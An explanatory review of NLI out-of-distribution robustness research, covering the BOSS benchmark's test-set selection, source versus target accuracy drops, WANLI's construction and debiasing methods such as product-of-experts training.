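In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers had been choosing test sets by popularity. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three out-of-distribution test sets. They allowed at most one dataset per text source, looked for low similarity to the training data, and preferred datasets on which a trained model's score fell furthest. For NLI, they trained on MultiNLI and tested on ANLI, WANLI and ContractNLI, a set of legal contracts.

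The three rules classify some datasets differently. GLUE-X treats SNLI and the mismatched set as OOD, but Yuan and colleagues left both out of BOSS because they judged them too similar to the training data. BOSS treats WANLI as OOD, but WANLI fails the independence rule because GPT-3 generated its examples using MultiNLI examples as models.

The GenBench taxonomy, from the 2022 review that introduced the category "assumed shift", can describe such choices. It classifies a shift by type, such as covariate or assumed, and by source. The shift may arise because two natural datasets differ, because researchers split one natural dataset in an unusual way, or because they generated some or all of the data to have particular properties.

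Under this scheme, ContractNLI is probably a natural shift from MultiNLI, while ANLI and WANLI are generated shifts. An annotator-disjoint split divides existing data in an unusual way. The type of shift is harder to determine, because comparing texts can show that p(x) changed but not whether p(y | x) did.

### Comparing datasets by their average embedding

To measure similarity, Yuan and colleagues used SimCSE, a neural network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of each dataset's n texts to get its centroid, then calculated the cosine similarity between centroids:

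c_A = (1/n) · Σ embedding(x_i)

similarity(A, B) = 100 · (c_A · c_B) / (|c_A| |c_B|)

A score of 100 means the centroids point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated. The researchers also trained T5-large on MultiNLI, where it scored 89.4%, and tested it on every candidate. The drops below are calculated from their figures.

| Candidate | Similarity to MultiNLI | Accuracy | Drop in points | Included in BOSS |
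|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 85.2 | 63.3% | 26.1 | yes |
| CommitmentBank | 68.1 | 63.4% | 26.0 | no |
| SNLI | 47.4 | 87.3% | 2.1 | no |
| DocNLI | 34.9 | 75.7% | 13.7 | no |
| ANLI | 16.3 | 36.2% | 53.2 | yes |
| ContractNLI | 3.6 | 37.1% | 52.3 | yes |
| BioNLI | 2.3 | 77.6% | 11.8 | no |

The benchmark excludes SNLI and CommitmentBank as too similar to MultiNLI but includes WANLI, which is the most similar of all. The reason given is that a dataset based on MultiNLI would naturally resemble it. That explains WANLI's high similarity score but doesn't make the two datasets any less similar.

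More fundamentally, the measure can't detect a change in who writes the hypotheses, because Yuan and colleagues gave SimCSE only the premises, which in MultiNLI come from the researchers. The GPT-4 version of SNLI's development set, for example, uses SNLI's own premises, so it would score 100 even though all its hypotheses are new.

Similarity also poorly predicts how much a model's performance will drop. Among BOSS's question-answering candidates, the passages in AdvQA, an adversarial dataset, had a similarity of 96.3 to SQuAD's, but the F1 score of a model trained on SQuAD fell from 93.1 to 51.2 on AdvQA. The four rebuilt SQuAD test sets together had a similarity of only 42.8 to SQuAD, and the model's F1 score on them was 89.0.

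Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* when they moved models between five MultiNLI genres. The difference in word frequencies between two genres was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with the drop in accuracy.

### Selecting for large drops

The average drop is 43.9 points on the three NLI test sets in BOSS, compared with 13.4 on the four rejected candidates. Some of that contrast is artificial, because two of the rejected candidates, DocNLI and BioNLI, have only two labels and are easier to guess. But if researchers choose test sets partly because models do badly on them, the benchmark will show a large loss. Its average doesn't estimate what a model would lose on a typical new dataset.

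BOSS excluded the rebuilt SQuAD sets because of the same preference, since they were the least challenging of the remaining candidates. They were also the best-controlled comparison available. BOSS's SQuAD model scored between 37.5 and 63.8 on the three sets that replaced them.

Yuan and colleagues chose difficult tests because some dataset pairs would make distribution shift look like a solved problem. For example, a model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9% on Amazon and 92.7% on IMDb film reviews. Selecting for difficulty suits a stress test, which is meant to find weaknesses, but the result doesn't show how much performance normally drops when the dataset changes.

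### The V-shaped relation

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model that improves on MultiNLI also improves on other NLI data. They varied the size of the model, the number of training steps, the amount of training data and the number of parameters they adjusted, then plotted accuracy on the original dataset against accuracy on each OOD set.

For most pairs of datasets in sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and named-entity recognition, the in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores rose together in a roughly straight line. The OOD score usually rose more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved. In question answering, the OOD score rose slowly at first and then faster.

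For NLI, however, accuracy on all three OOD sets first fell and then recovered as accuracy on MultiNLI rose, forming a V. The V is shallow for ANLI, where the plotted scores lie between about 28% and 38% and guessing would give 33%. Each of those scores has a sampling error of about ±1.6 points, and the researchers removed outliers by hand to make the fitted lines clearer. WANLI scores range much more widely, from about 20% to over 60%.

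Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn a "distractor task", such as detecting word overlap between premise and hypothesis, and only later learn inference. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer for 60% of MultiNLI but only 25% of ANLI, while properly comparing the sentences gives 90% and 45%:

| What the model does | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| guesses | 33% | 33% |
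| uses the shortcut on every example | 60% | 25% |
| uses the shortcut on half and compares sentences on half | 75% | 35% |
| compares sentences on every example | 90% | 45% |

This would produce a V-shaped curve, but the researchers didn't test which cues their models used at each stage. For ANLI, the way examples were selected could have the same effect. Its test set contains only examples that fooled models whose training data included MultiNLI. A new model may become similar enough to those models during training to repeat their mistakes, before it becomes good enough to avoid them.

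On ContractNLI, part of the initial fall may come from how common each label is in the test set. Without fine-tuning, T5-3B, a larger version of the model, scored 37.16% on WANLI. That is exactly the share of entailments in WANLI's test set, so the model evidently answered "entailment" every time. It scored 46.29% on ContractNLI, presumably for the same reason. If the smaller versions started out the same way, their scores could have fallen only because they began to give other answers. The fully trained T5-large scored 37.1% on ContractNLI, less than it could have got by always answering "entailment".

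Yang and colleagues, who also trained on MultiNLI, found a nearly linear relation between MultiNLI and OOD scores. Their 19 fine-tuned models scored 81.9% to 89.5% on MultiNLI, and each lost 11.4 to 13.2 points on the three OOD sets in GLUE-X. But all 19 were fully trained, so even if the relation were V-shaped, they would fall only on its rising side.

### What changes besides the annotators

The table compares MultiNLI with the three NLI test sets in BOSS. The last row gives RoBERTa-large's approximate accuracy after training on each dataset's own examples, where available.

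| | MultiNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | ten genres of English | mostly Wikipedia | legal contracts | text generated by GPT-3 |
| Average premise in the test set | 19 words | 54 words | 1,709 words | 17 words |
| Writer of the hypotheses | 387 crowdworkers | other crowdworkers | one fixed list for all contracts | GPT-3, with few human revisions |
| Protocol | one hypothesis per label | hypotheses that fool a model | the same hypotheses for every contract | pairs modeled on difficult MultiNLI examples |
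| Label convention | majority of five votes | writer's label, confirmed by checkers | verdict on a whole contract | two workers, with a random choice if they disagree |
| Difficulty | 91% | 55% | relevant clause must be found in a long document | 75% |

The factor in each row could affect accuracy, so a lower score on one of these sets can't be attributed to its annotators alone. ContractNLI doesn't have crowdworkers write a new hypothesis for each contract, so the usual explanation, that writers' habits changed, barely applies. In WANLI, a language model writes the new examples.

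WANLI's label convention alone could account for a sizeable part of its drop. Liu and colleagues report that two workers' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.60. This measure adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two workers who labelled at random in WANLI's label proportions would agree about 39% of the time, so a kappa of 0.60 implies that the actual workers agreed on about 76% of examples. For the other 24%, the researchers picked one of the two labels at random, and no model can predict that choice more than half the time on average. An ideal model would therefore score about 88%. Part of T5-large's 26-point drop on WANLI may come from this limit, although MultiNLI's labels also contain some errors.

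Smaller changes to MultiNLI reduce accuracy far less. When Calderon and colleagues trained DeBERTa-large on one genre and tested it on another, with the same protocol and pool of writers, it lost 1.5 points on average. Geva and colleagues changed only the writers, and accuracy hardly changed on average. The two results can't simply be added together, since new writers may matter more under a different protocol, but they make it unlikely that new writers explain most of a drop of 26 or 53 points.

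### Harder data or unfamiliar data

A model can score lower on a second dataset because that dataset is harder, as well as because the model fails to generalise. Suppose a model trained on dataset A scores 90% on A and 75% on dataset B, while a model trained on B scores 80% on B. Then B's difficulty accounts for 10 points of the 15-point drop, and unfamiliarity with B accounts for only 5.

Calderon and colleagues use this reasoning to define two kinds of drop. The source drop compares the model's score on the new dataset with its score on the old one, as most studies do. The target drop compares it with the score of a model trained on the new dataset. If acc(A→B) is the accuracy of a model trained on A and tested on B, then

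source drop = acc(A→A) − acc(A→B)

target drop = acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)

source drop = target drop + [acc(A→A) − acc(B→B)]

The bracketed term measures the difference in difficulty. Two papers report results for RoBERTa-large that allow a rough version of this calculation for ANLI and WANLI. Liu and colleagues trained the model on each dataset and tested it on the other sets. The table takes the accuracy on MultiNLI itself, 90.6%, from *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (Aluguvelly, 2026).

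| Test set | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on the test set's own training data | Source drop | Difference in difficulty | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 32.4% | 55.2% | 58.2 | 35.3 | 22.8 |
| WANLI | 64.6% | 75.4% | 25.9 | 15.2 | 10.8 |

About 60% of each source drop comes from the harder test set. For ANLI this share is probably too high, because the opposing model got most of the training examples right, while the test set contains only verified errors. Better-matched training data might raise the 55.2% and so increase the target drop. The target drop also includes the effects of the new source text, protocol and label convention, so it doesn't measure annotator effects alone.

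If the shifted test set is easier than the source test set, a small drop in score can hide a larger loss from the shift. In BOSS, T5-large scored 2.1 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI, the source dataset. But Aluguvelly's RoBERTa-large, which was trained on SNLI, scored 93.1% on SNLI, nearly 6 points above T5-large. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the shift to SNLI may be more significant than the 2.1-point drop suggests.

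Calderon and colleagues studied more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven tasks and 21 models. They concluded that a large source drop often reflects a harder test set, and that test sets built to be challenging exaggerate the problem. For fine-tuned NLI models, the difference in difficulty explained 83% of the variation in source drops but only 6% of the variation in target drops. This contrast is partly due to the definition of source drop, which includes the difference in difficulty. Even so, ranking test sets by source drop, as BOSS does, will tend to select the hardest ones.

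### The case for changing many things at once

Deployment also changes many things at once. A company that trains an NLI model on MultiNLI and uses it to check statements about contracts will have new documents, new authors, longer texts and perhaps a different definition of contradiction. If the model scores 37% on contracts, the company shouldn't use it, whatever the cause. For that decision, the combined drop in accuracy is more useful than a careful estimate of the effect of new writers.

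A shared set of difficult tests also helps researchers compare methods. Yuan and colleagues tried five techniques for improving robustness and found that none consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. The raw scores still need careful interpretation. One technique, which randomly edits the training text, raised accuracy on ContractNLI from 37.1% to 46.3% but lowered it on MultiNLI from 89.4% to 65.6%. The higher ContractNLI score is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "entailment".

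On GLUE-X, people averaged 87.1 on the original tasks and 80.1 on the out-of-distribution versions, while the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6. People lost about half as many points as the model, so harder examples or different label conventions probably explain a good part of the model's loss. Yang and colleagues were still revising the human scores for three of the eight tasks.

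To find the cause of a drop in accuracy, researchers have to change fewer things between the original and shifted tests. Aluguvelly kept the pairs and labels of SNLI's validation set but changed the wording. Replacing ordinary words with slang, such as "friend" with "homie", lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points for ELECTRA-small and RoBERTa-large. Adding a phrase such as "no cap" or "deadass" to every hypothesis lowered it by 8.9 points for ELECTRA-small and 3.4 points for RoBERTa-large.

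The added phrases resemble a verbal habit shared by a new group of writers. They carry no information about the label, yet ELECTRA-small labeled more entailments as contradictions after they were added. Few real groups would put such a phrase in every sentence, so the experiment exaggerates the change. But because the rest of each pair stayed the same, the drop in accuracy must come from the added phrase.

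### Large language models and unknown training data

BOSS also includes early results for large language models given a few examples in the prompt. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, shown examples from MultiNLI, scored 71.2% on MultiNLI, 50.9% on ANLI and 53.3% on WANLI. Fine-tuned T5-large did better on MultiNLI and WANLI but worse on ANLI.

When the prompt used ANLI's own examples, text-davinci-003 scored 49.9% on ANLI. Its source drop was about 20 points, but its target drop was slightly negative. Using examples from another dataset did not hurt performance, so the lower score on ANLI must have another cause, such as harder questions. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported a similar difference for GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 71.9% on SNLI and 56.1% on ANLI with eight examples per prompt.

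Those models are several generations old. In Calderon and colleagues' tests on MultiNLI genres, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of about 86 when given examples from a different genre, compared with 87 when given examples from the same genre. In April 2026, Aluguvelly reported that GPT-4o-mini scored 87.9% on SNLI and 82.6% on MultiNLI without any examples. GPT-4o-mini is a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, so these scores probably understate what the best models of 2026 can do. They also don't show how such models would do on ANLI, whose examples are much harder.

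RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, still beat GPT-4o-mini by 5 points on SNLI and 8 on MultiNLI. The comparison favours RoBERTa-large, which learned each dataset's labelling convention by fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples. GPT-4o-mini was given only the names of the labels, which don't specify, for instance, whether to assume that two sentences about a boat sinking refer to the same boat.

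It is also unclear which test sets are OOD for a large language model. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) uses the usual definition of OOD generalisation, which is relative to the training distribution, but developers often don't disclose their training data. Yang and colleagues noted this lack of disclosure for ChatGPT, and warned that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 might have trained on GLUE-X's datasets.

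A model's training data can overlap with a public dataset in several ways. It may include the Wikipedia passages behind ANLI without the hypotheses or labels, which makes the source text familiar to the model but doesn't reveal the answers. It may include ANLI's 162,865 public training examples, in which case the test set is no more OOD for the model than for one fine-tuned on ANLI. Or it may include the test examples with their labels, in which case the model may have memorised some of the answers.

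If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the test set and has accuracy a on the rest, its score will be

score = c + (1 − c) · a

A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised 20% of the answers scores 68%, the same as a model that has memorised nothing and is right 68% of the time. Memorisation can also hide the effect of a change of writers, because a model that relies heavily on the habits of MultiNLI's writers might still score well on another group's test set if it has seen the answers.

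Yuan and colleagues concluded that the only confirmed shift for such models is a shift over time, which requires test data released after the model's training data ends. New data, such as the private maths problems in GSM1k, rules out memorised answers. It doesn't guarantee a new distribution, though, because new workers following the old instructions may repeat many of the old patterns.

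## Does removing the cues close the gap?

If a model loses accuracy on new writers' examples because it learned the old writers' cues, removing those cues should recover some of the accuracy. Researchers have tried this by changing how they collect data and how they train models. Several of these changes help on tests designed so that a cue misleads the model, but most have made little difference on ordinary data by other writers.

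### Linguists who watch for cues

In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) had three groups of Mechanical Turk workers write hypotheses for magazine premises from MultiNLI over five weekly rounds. The baseline group of 37 followed much the same procedure as MultiNLI's writers. A second group of 30 received new instructions after each round from linguists who had examined its data. A third group of 32 got the same treatment and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

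The linguists used PMI to find the words that best predicted each label, and in each round they banned five to seven more words from hypotheses with that label. They also paid small bonuses for optional challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that shared no nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs with the premise.

The cues were weaker in both guided groups' data. A hypothesis-only model scored lower on it than on the baseline group's data, and the difference grew over the rounds, although the evidence for that growth is weak (p = 0.049). A classifier given only the amount of word overlap beat the majority-class baseline by 9.5 points on the baseline group's data, and by 8.1 and 6.9 points on the guided groups' data.

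The guided data were also about 5 points harder for RoBERTa. Parrish and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model trained only on MultiNLI, to which all three groups were equally new:

| Test examples | Baseline group | Linguists | Linguists and chatroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, before any constraints | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| Rounds 1 to 5 together | 87% | 82% | 84% |

In round 1, the two guided groups averaged 84%, the same as the baseline group. Over all five rounds, the guided groups averaged 83% and the baseline group averaged 87%. Most of the difference therefore came from the baseline data becoming easier, perhaps because those writers settled into routines. Less certain labels in the guided groups may also have contributed, since agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.64 in those groups and 0.71 in the baseline group.

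Training on the guided data didn't help models on examples written by other people. RoBERTa did about equally well on MultiNLI's mismatched set and on ANLI whichever group's data it was trained on. The mismatched set is a fair test of how models handle new writers' examples, because different people wrote it years earlier under a procedure close to the baseline group's.

Performance on HANS, which tests whether models rely on word overlap, improved somewhat after the linguists began paying for hypotheses with no overlap or complete overlap. The improvement was statistically significant only for a model that had first been trained on MultiNLI. The intervention seems to have helped mainly with the weakness it targeted.

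A larger intervention might do more. Each group produced only 15,000 training examples. Workers attempted the optional challenges in only 29% of examples in one guided group and 21% in the other. The linguists' time raised the cost per example by 31%, or by 59% with the chatroom, which had no measurable benefit.

Parrish and colleagues also summarise two earlier comparisons with negative results. In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) paired sentences automatically and had workers only label them, so nobody wrote a sentence to fit a label. The resulting dataset was still no better than one made in the usual way. In *Collecting Entailment Data for Pretraining*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) kept human writers but constrained what they could write. They found no improvement in transfer learning, in which a model trains on one dataset before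 learning another task.

### How WANLI was made, and what it improved

WANLI is the main exception to these negative results. Liu and colleagues began by training RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and recording its predictions after each epoch (a full pass through the data). They looked for "ambiguous" examples, where the model's confidence in the correct label varied most between epochs. Such examples tend to contain fewer spurious cues.

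For each ambiguous example, they found the four examples with the same label that were closest to it in the model's internal representation. The examples in each group often shared a pattern of reasoning. In one MultiNLI pair, for example, a 5 percent chance that a part is free of defects entails a 95 percent chance of a defect. They gave GPT-3 all five examples, and it generated new ones, including a pair in which 1 percent of seats are vacant and 99 percent are occupied.

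The researchers then kept the half of GPT-3's examples that they expected to be most ambiguous. They couldn't use the original measure, because the new examples had no labels yet. For each example x, they calculated

σ(x) = max over labels y of [standard deviation over epochs e of p_e(y | x)]

where p_e(y | x) is the probability that the model assigned to label y after epoch e. A high value means that the model kept changing its mind about at least one label. Two crowdworkers then reviewed each remaining example. In pilot studies, workers who revised the text too freely had often put the familiar artifacts back in, so the final instructions asked for minimal changes.

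WANLI has weaker hypothesis-only cues than MultiNLI. With balanced labels and equal amounts of data, a fastText classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI's hypotheses and 49.6% on MultiNLI's. But WANLI has its own cues. "Second" and "was" correlate with particular labels for no obvious reason, and a classifier that sees only the premise scores 42.9%. That is impossible in MultiNLI because each premise appears with all three labels.

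Training RoBERTa-large on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raised its scores on all eight outside test sets by 1.8 to 28.7 points. The table shows results for HANS, ANLI and a set of expert-written diagnostic examples. Z-Aug is a set of machine-generated examples that other researchers filtered to reduce spurious correlations.

| Training data | Examples | HANS | ANLI | Diagnostic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
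| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1% | 32.4% | 68.5% |
| MultiNLI and Z-Aug | 754,000 | 80.5% | 33.4% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI and WANLI | 496,000 | 82.0% | 36.8% | 71.6% |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3% | 41.1% | 72.7% |

Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the results worse, even though it gave the model almost five times as much data. On ANLI, this may be because the test set consists of mistakes by models that had trained on MultiNLI. That can't explain the loss of 7 points on HANS, which probably happened because MultiNLI's many easy examples teach the word-overlap shortcut that HANS was built to expose.

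Weaker cues may not have caused these gains, because WANLI also has different premises, harder reasoning and a different balance of labels. Liu and colleagues didn't test the parts of their procedure separately, because each test would have meant collecting another large dataset. The eight test sets also don't include SNLI, which would have been the closest to an ordinary dataset written by other people.

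### Training with a product of experts

Researchers can also leave the data alone and discourage the model from learning the cues. In product-of-experts training, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) applied to known dataset biases in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, a separate "bias model" first learns to predict the label from the cues alone. It might be a hypothesis-only classifier. The main model then trains as one half of a pair, whose combined prediction for label y is

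combined(y) = main(y) · bias(y) / Σ_k main(k) · bias(k)

where k runs over the three labels. At test time, the researchers discard the bias model and use the main model alone.

Suppose a hypothesis contains "nobody", and the bias model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each. The main model hasn't learned anything yet, so it gives each label one third. The combined prediction is then the same as the bias model's. The training signal for the correct label is proportional to 1 minus its predicted probability:

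| Correct label | Signal in ordinary training | Signal with the bias model |
|---|---|---|
| contradiction | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| entailment | 0.67 | 0.9 |

If the label is contradiction, the bias model already accounts for most of it, so the main model learns little from the example. If the label is entailment, the cue is misleading, and the main model learns more than it would in ordinary training.

Mathew's study from April 2026 uses the same name for a simpler method, which multiplies each example's loss by a weight proportional to

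1 / confidence^λ

Here confidence is the bias model's highest probability for any label, and λ is 1.5. By this formula, the example with "nobody" gets about a quarter of the weight of an example with no cue at all, whether or not the cue is right. The method therefore also plays down the misleading examples, from which a model could learn not to trust the cue. (The weights listed in the paper don't follow from its formula.)

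With this weighting, ELECTRA-Small scored 89.1% on SNLI, compared with 89.3% after ordinary training. Its answers matched the hypothesis-only model's in 45.0% of cases, down from 49.85%. Mathew treats the decrease as a reduction in bias, but even a perfect model would match the hypothesis-only model as often as that model was right. Mathew gives two figures for the hypothesis-only model's accuracy, 45.8% and 57.7%. The weighting brought the main model closer to the ideal rate of agreement if the first is correct, but moved it further away if the second is. All the tests used SNLI or examples that Mathew had constructed, so they don't measure performance on other writers' data.

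### Removing the hypothesis's information

Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, started from a different training goal. An ordinary model learns p(label | premise, hypothesis), which it can partly predict from the hypothesis. They wanted a model that would predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, since nobody can do that by ignoring the premise. By Bayes' rule,

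log p(premise | label, hypothesis) = log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − log p(label | hypothesis) + log p(premise | hypothesis)

They treated the last term as a constant, which leaves the ordinary goal minus a penalty for whatever the hypothesis reveals about the label. To apply the penalty, they added a classifier that predicts the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis. Training improves this classifier while changing the representation to make the label harder to predict. This is called adversarial training, though unlike adversarial collection it involves no human writers.

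The method worked on an artificial task in which a pair is true if both strings start with the same letter. In the training data, every true pair also had a "c" at the end of the hypothesis. An ordinary model learned to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. With a strong enough penalty, the model scored 100%.

On real data, the effect was much smaller. Belinkov and colleagues trained a pre-BERT neural network on SNLI and tested it on 12 other sets, tuning the strength of the penalty on each set's development data. Scores improved on nine of the sets, mostly by less than 2 points, and accuracy on SNLI fell by 1.1 points on average.

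MultiNLI is the most relevant target because different people wrote it using nearly the same procedure as SNLI. The ordinary model scored 84.2% on SNLI but only 45.9% and 47.6% on MultiNLI's two development sets. Adversarial training raised the MultiNLI scores by 1.4 and 1.7 points, less than 5% of the drop from SNLI. With a stronger penalty, the gains shrank to 0.3 and 0.6 points.

Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI and MultiNLI have similar biases. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI beat the majority-class baseline on MultiNLI by about 10 points, but did worse than the baseline on the other target sets they compared. SNLI's cues therefore still help on MultiNLI, so a model gains little there by ignoring them.

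Another version gives the extra classifier a random premise along with the hypothesis. Some of its gains were much larger, but they probably don't reflect better inference. The last column gives the majority-class baselines from Poliak's 2018 study of the same datasets.

| Test set | Ordinary training | With random premises | Always choosing the most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.6% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
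| ADD-1 | 66.2% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| SPR | 52.5% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | 50.9% | 57.0% | 57.5% |

All four improved scores are within 2 points of what a model would get by always giving the same answer. The model with the best settings for ADD-1 also lost almost 50 points on SNLI, falling to 34.6%, about the same as guessing.

### How filtering creates new cues

Filtering removes the examples that a model could solve with a cue. Researchers can apply the filtering algorithm AFLite to training data as well as test data. But it discards examples that simple classifiers usually get right, which can make a cue predict a different label instead of removing the cue.

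Suppose 1,000 hypotheses contain "no", of which 800 are contradictions, 100 are neutral and 100 are entailments. Simple classifiers learn that "no" means contradiction, so they get the 800 contradictions right and the other 200 wrong. If the filter discards 95% of the contradictions and keeps everything else, this is the result:

| | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Share of contradictions |
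|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 100 | 100 | 80% |
| After discarding 95% of the contradictions | 40 | 100 | 100 | 17% |
| After discarding 87.5% of the contradictions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |

After the 95% cut, "no" is evidence against contradiction. A model trained on the filtered data can learn this new cue, and will do worse on text by people who use "no" in the ordinary way. Only a cut of exactly 87.5% makes the word uninformative, and the right figure is different for every word. Even then, phrases containing "no" could predict the label, as the argument about balancing datasets implies.

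Banning words during collection carries the same risk. In Parrish's study, a word banned from contradictions was still allowed elsewhere, and an optional challenge paid writers to use it with a different label. If everyone had complied, the word would have predicted the other labels instead. But the average association between words and labels fell in both guided groups, so any new cues were weaker than the ones they replaced.

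Adding examples can create cues too. In December 2025, Román Jaimes continued training ELECTRA-Small on SNLI pairs and on copies whose premises a language model had edited, as in his test set. Each hypothesis then appeared with two different labels, so the model could no longer predict the label from the hypothesis alone. It got both versions of a test pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.4% to 88.4% when its training data also included a fresh sample of ordinary SNLI pairs in every epoch, and to 84.1% without that sample.

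But the procedure never edits a premise to make a pair neutral. It turns entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other. A model that learned to recognise the language model's edits could therefore rule out "neutral" for any edited pair. The test pairs came from the same procedure, so this new cue would raise the score. Román Jaimes tested the model only on SNLI and these edited pairs. A test set with premises edited by people would show how much of the improvement remains without this cue.

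### Finding the shortcuts automatically

Most of these methods require researchers to decide in advance which cues to remove. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (August 2026) automated that step by having GPT-4o propose superficial patterns after seeing unlabelled MultiNLI examples. Each pattern, such as "more than half of the words overlap", is written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair.

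GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. The researchers removed faulty and duplicate ones, tested the rest for correlation with a label, and repeated the test on held-out data. They kept the ten highest-scoring patterns, which included three measures of word overlap, several kinds of negation, and hypotheses much longer than their premises. Most of these were already known, which suggests the procedure works.

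To find out whether a model relied on a pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o edit examples to remove it without changing the correct label. Removing negation words from hypotheses lowered the model's probability for contradiction by 7.9 points on average, and reducing word overlap lowered its probability for entailment by 11 to 15 points. By this test, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. But an edit can change more than its target, and they acknowledge that they couldn't hold everything else fixed. For example, a paraphrase with less word overlap may be harder to match to the premise.

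The pattern that neither model seemed to use had the strongest correlation with its label. It pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that models don't exploit every strong correlation. However, they had only 27 edited examples of the pattern, and they estimate that a test that small had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

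They then trained both models on MultiNLI with several debiasing methods. The table shows the method that did best on HANS, a version of product-of-experts that also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Training | SNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ordinary | 80.1% | 52.4% |
| BERT | debiased | 80.0% | 65.0% |
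| RoBERTa | ordinary | 84.3% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa | debiased | 84.4% | 78.6% |

Of the three recent studies, only this one tests models on data written by other people. Debiasing raised BERT's score by 12.6 points on HANS but did not improve its score on SNLI. On ANLI, RoBERTa with standard product-of-experts training scored 31.8%, 27.4% and 29.8% in the three rounds, all below the 33.3% expected from guessing. A more drastic method, which erases the patterns from the model's internal representation, lowered BERT's accuracy on SNLI to 62.6%.

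### Why the average can stay the same

The results on HANS are good evidence that cues cause errors when they point to the wrong label. The flat scores on SNLI don't rule out an effect of cues there, because debiasing can help on some examples and hurt on others.

Suppose a new group's test set has 400 hypotheses with a familiar cue. The cue points to the right label in 300 of them and the wrong one in 100. An ordinary model gets 95% of the 300 right and 60% of the 100, while a debiased model gets 90% and 75%:

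ordinary model: 0.95 × 300 + 0.60 × 100 = 345

debiased model: 0.90 × 300 + 0.75 × 100 = 345

The debiased model relies less on the cue but scores the same. If the cue were right in 200 cases and wrong in 200, the ordinary model would get 310 right and the debiased model 330. Debiasing therefore raises the average only if the new writers use the cue differently enough from the old ones. The SNLI and MultiNLI writers had similar instructions and share many habits. Researchers could check this explanation by reporting accuracy separately for examples where the cue is right and examples where it is wrong.

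The flat averages are evidence against the stronger claim that cues cause most of the loss between datasets. If cues did, weakening them should have recovered more than 1 or 2 of the 37 points that Belinkov's model lost on MultiNLI. Every method left some cues in place, but if that explained the small recovery, the stronger penalty should have helped more on MultiNLI, and it helped less.

None of these studies tested a debiased model on an annotator-disjoint split, which would be the most direct test of whether removing cues helps with new writers. OpenBookQA would suit this test better than MultiNLI, because accuracy fell sharply on questions from OpenBookQA's less productive writers but barely fell, on average, for new writers in MultiNLI. If debiasing reduced the drop on OpenBookQA without making the questions easier for a model that had never trained on that dataset, the writers' habits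 would be the likely cause.
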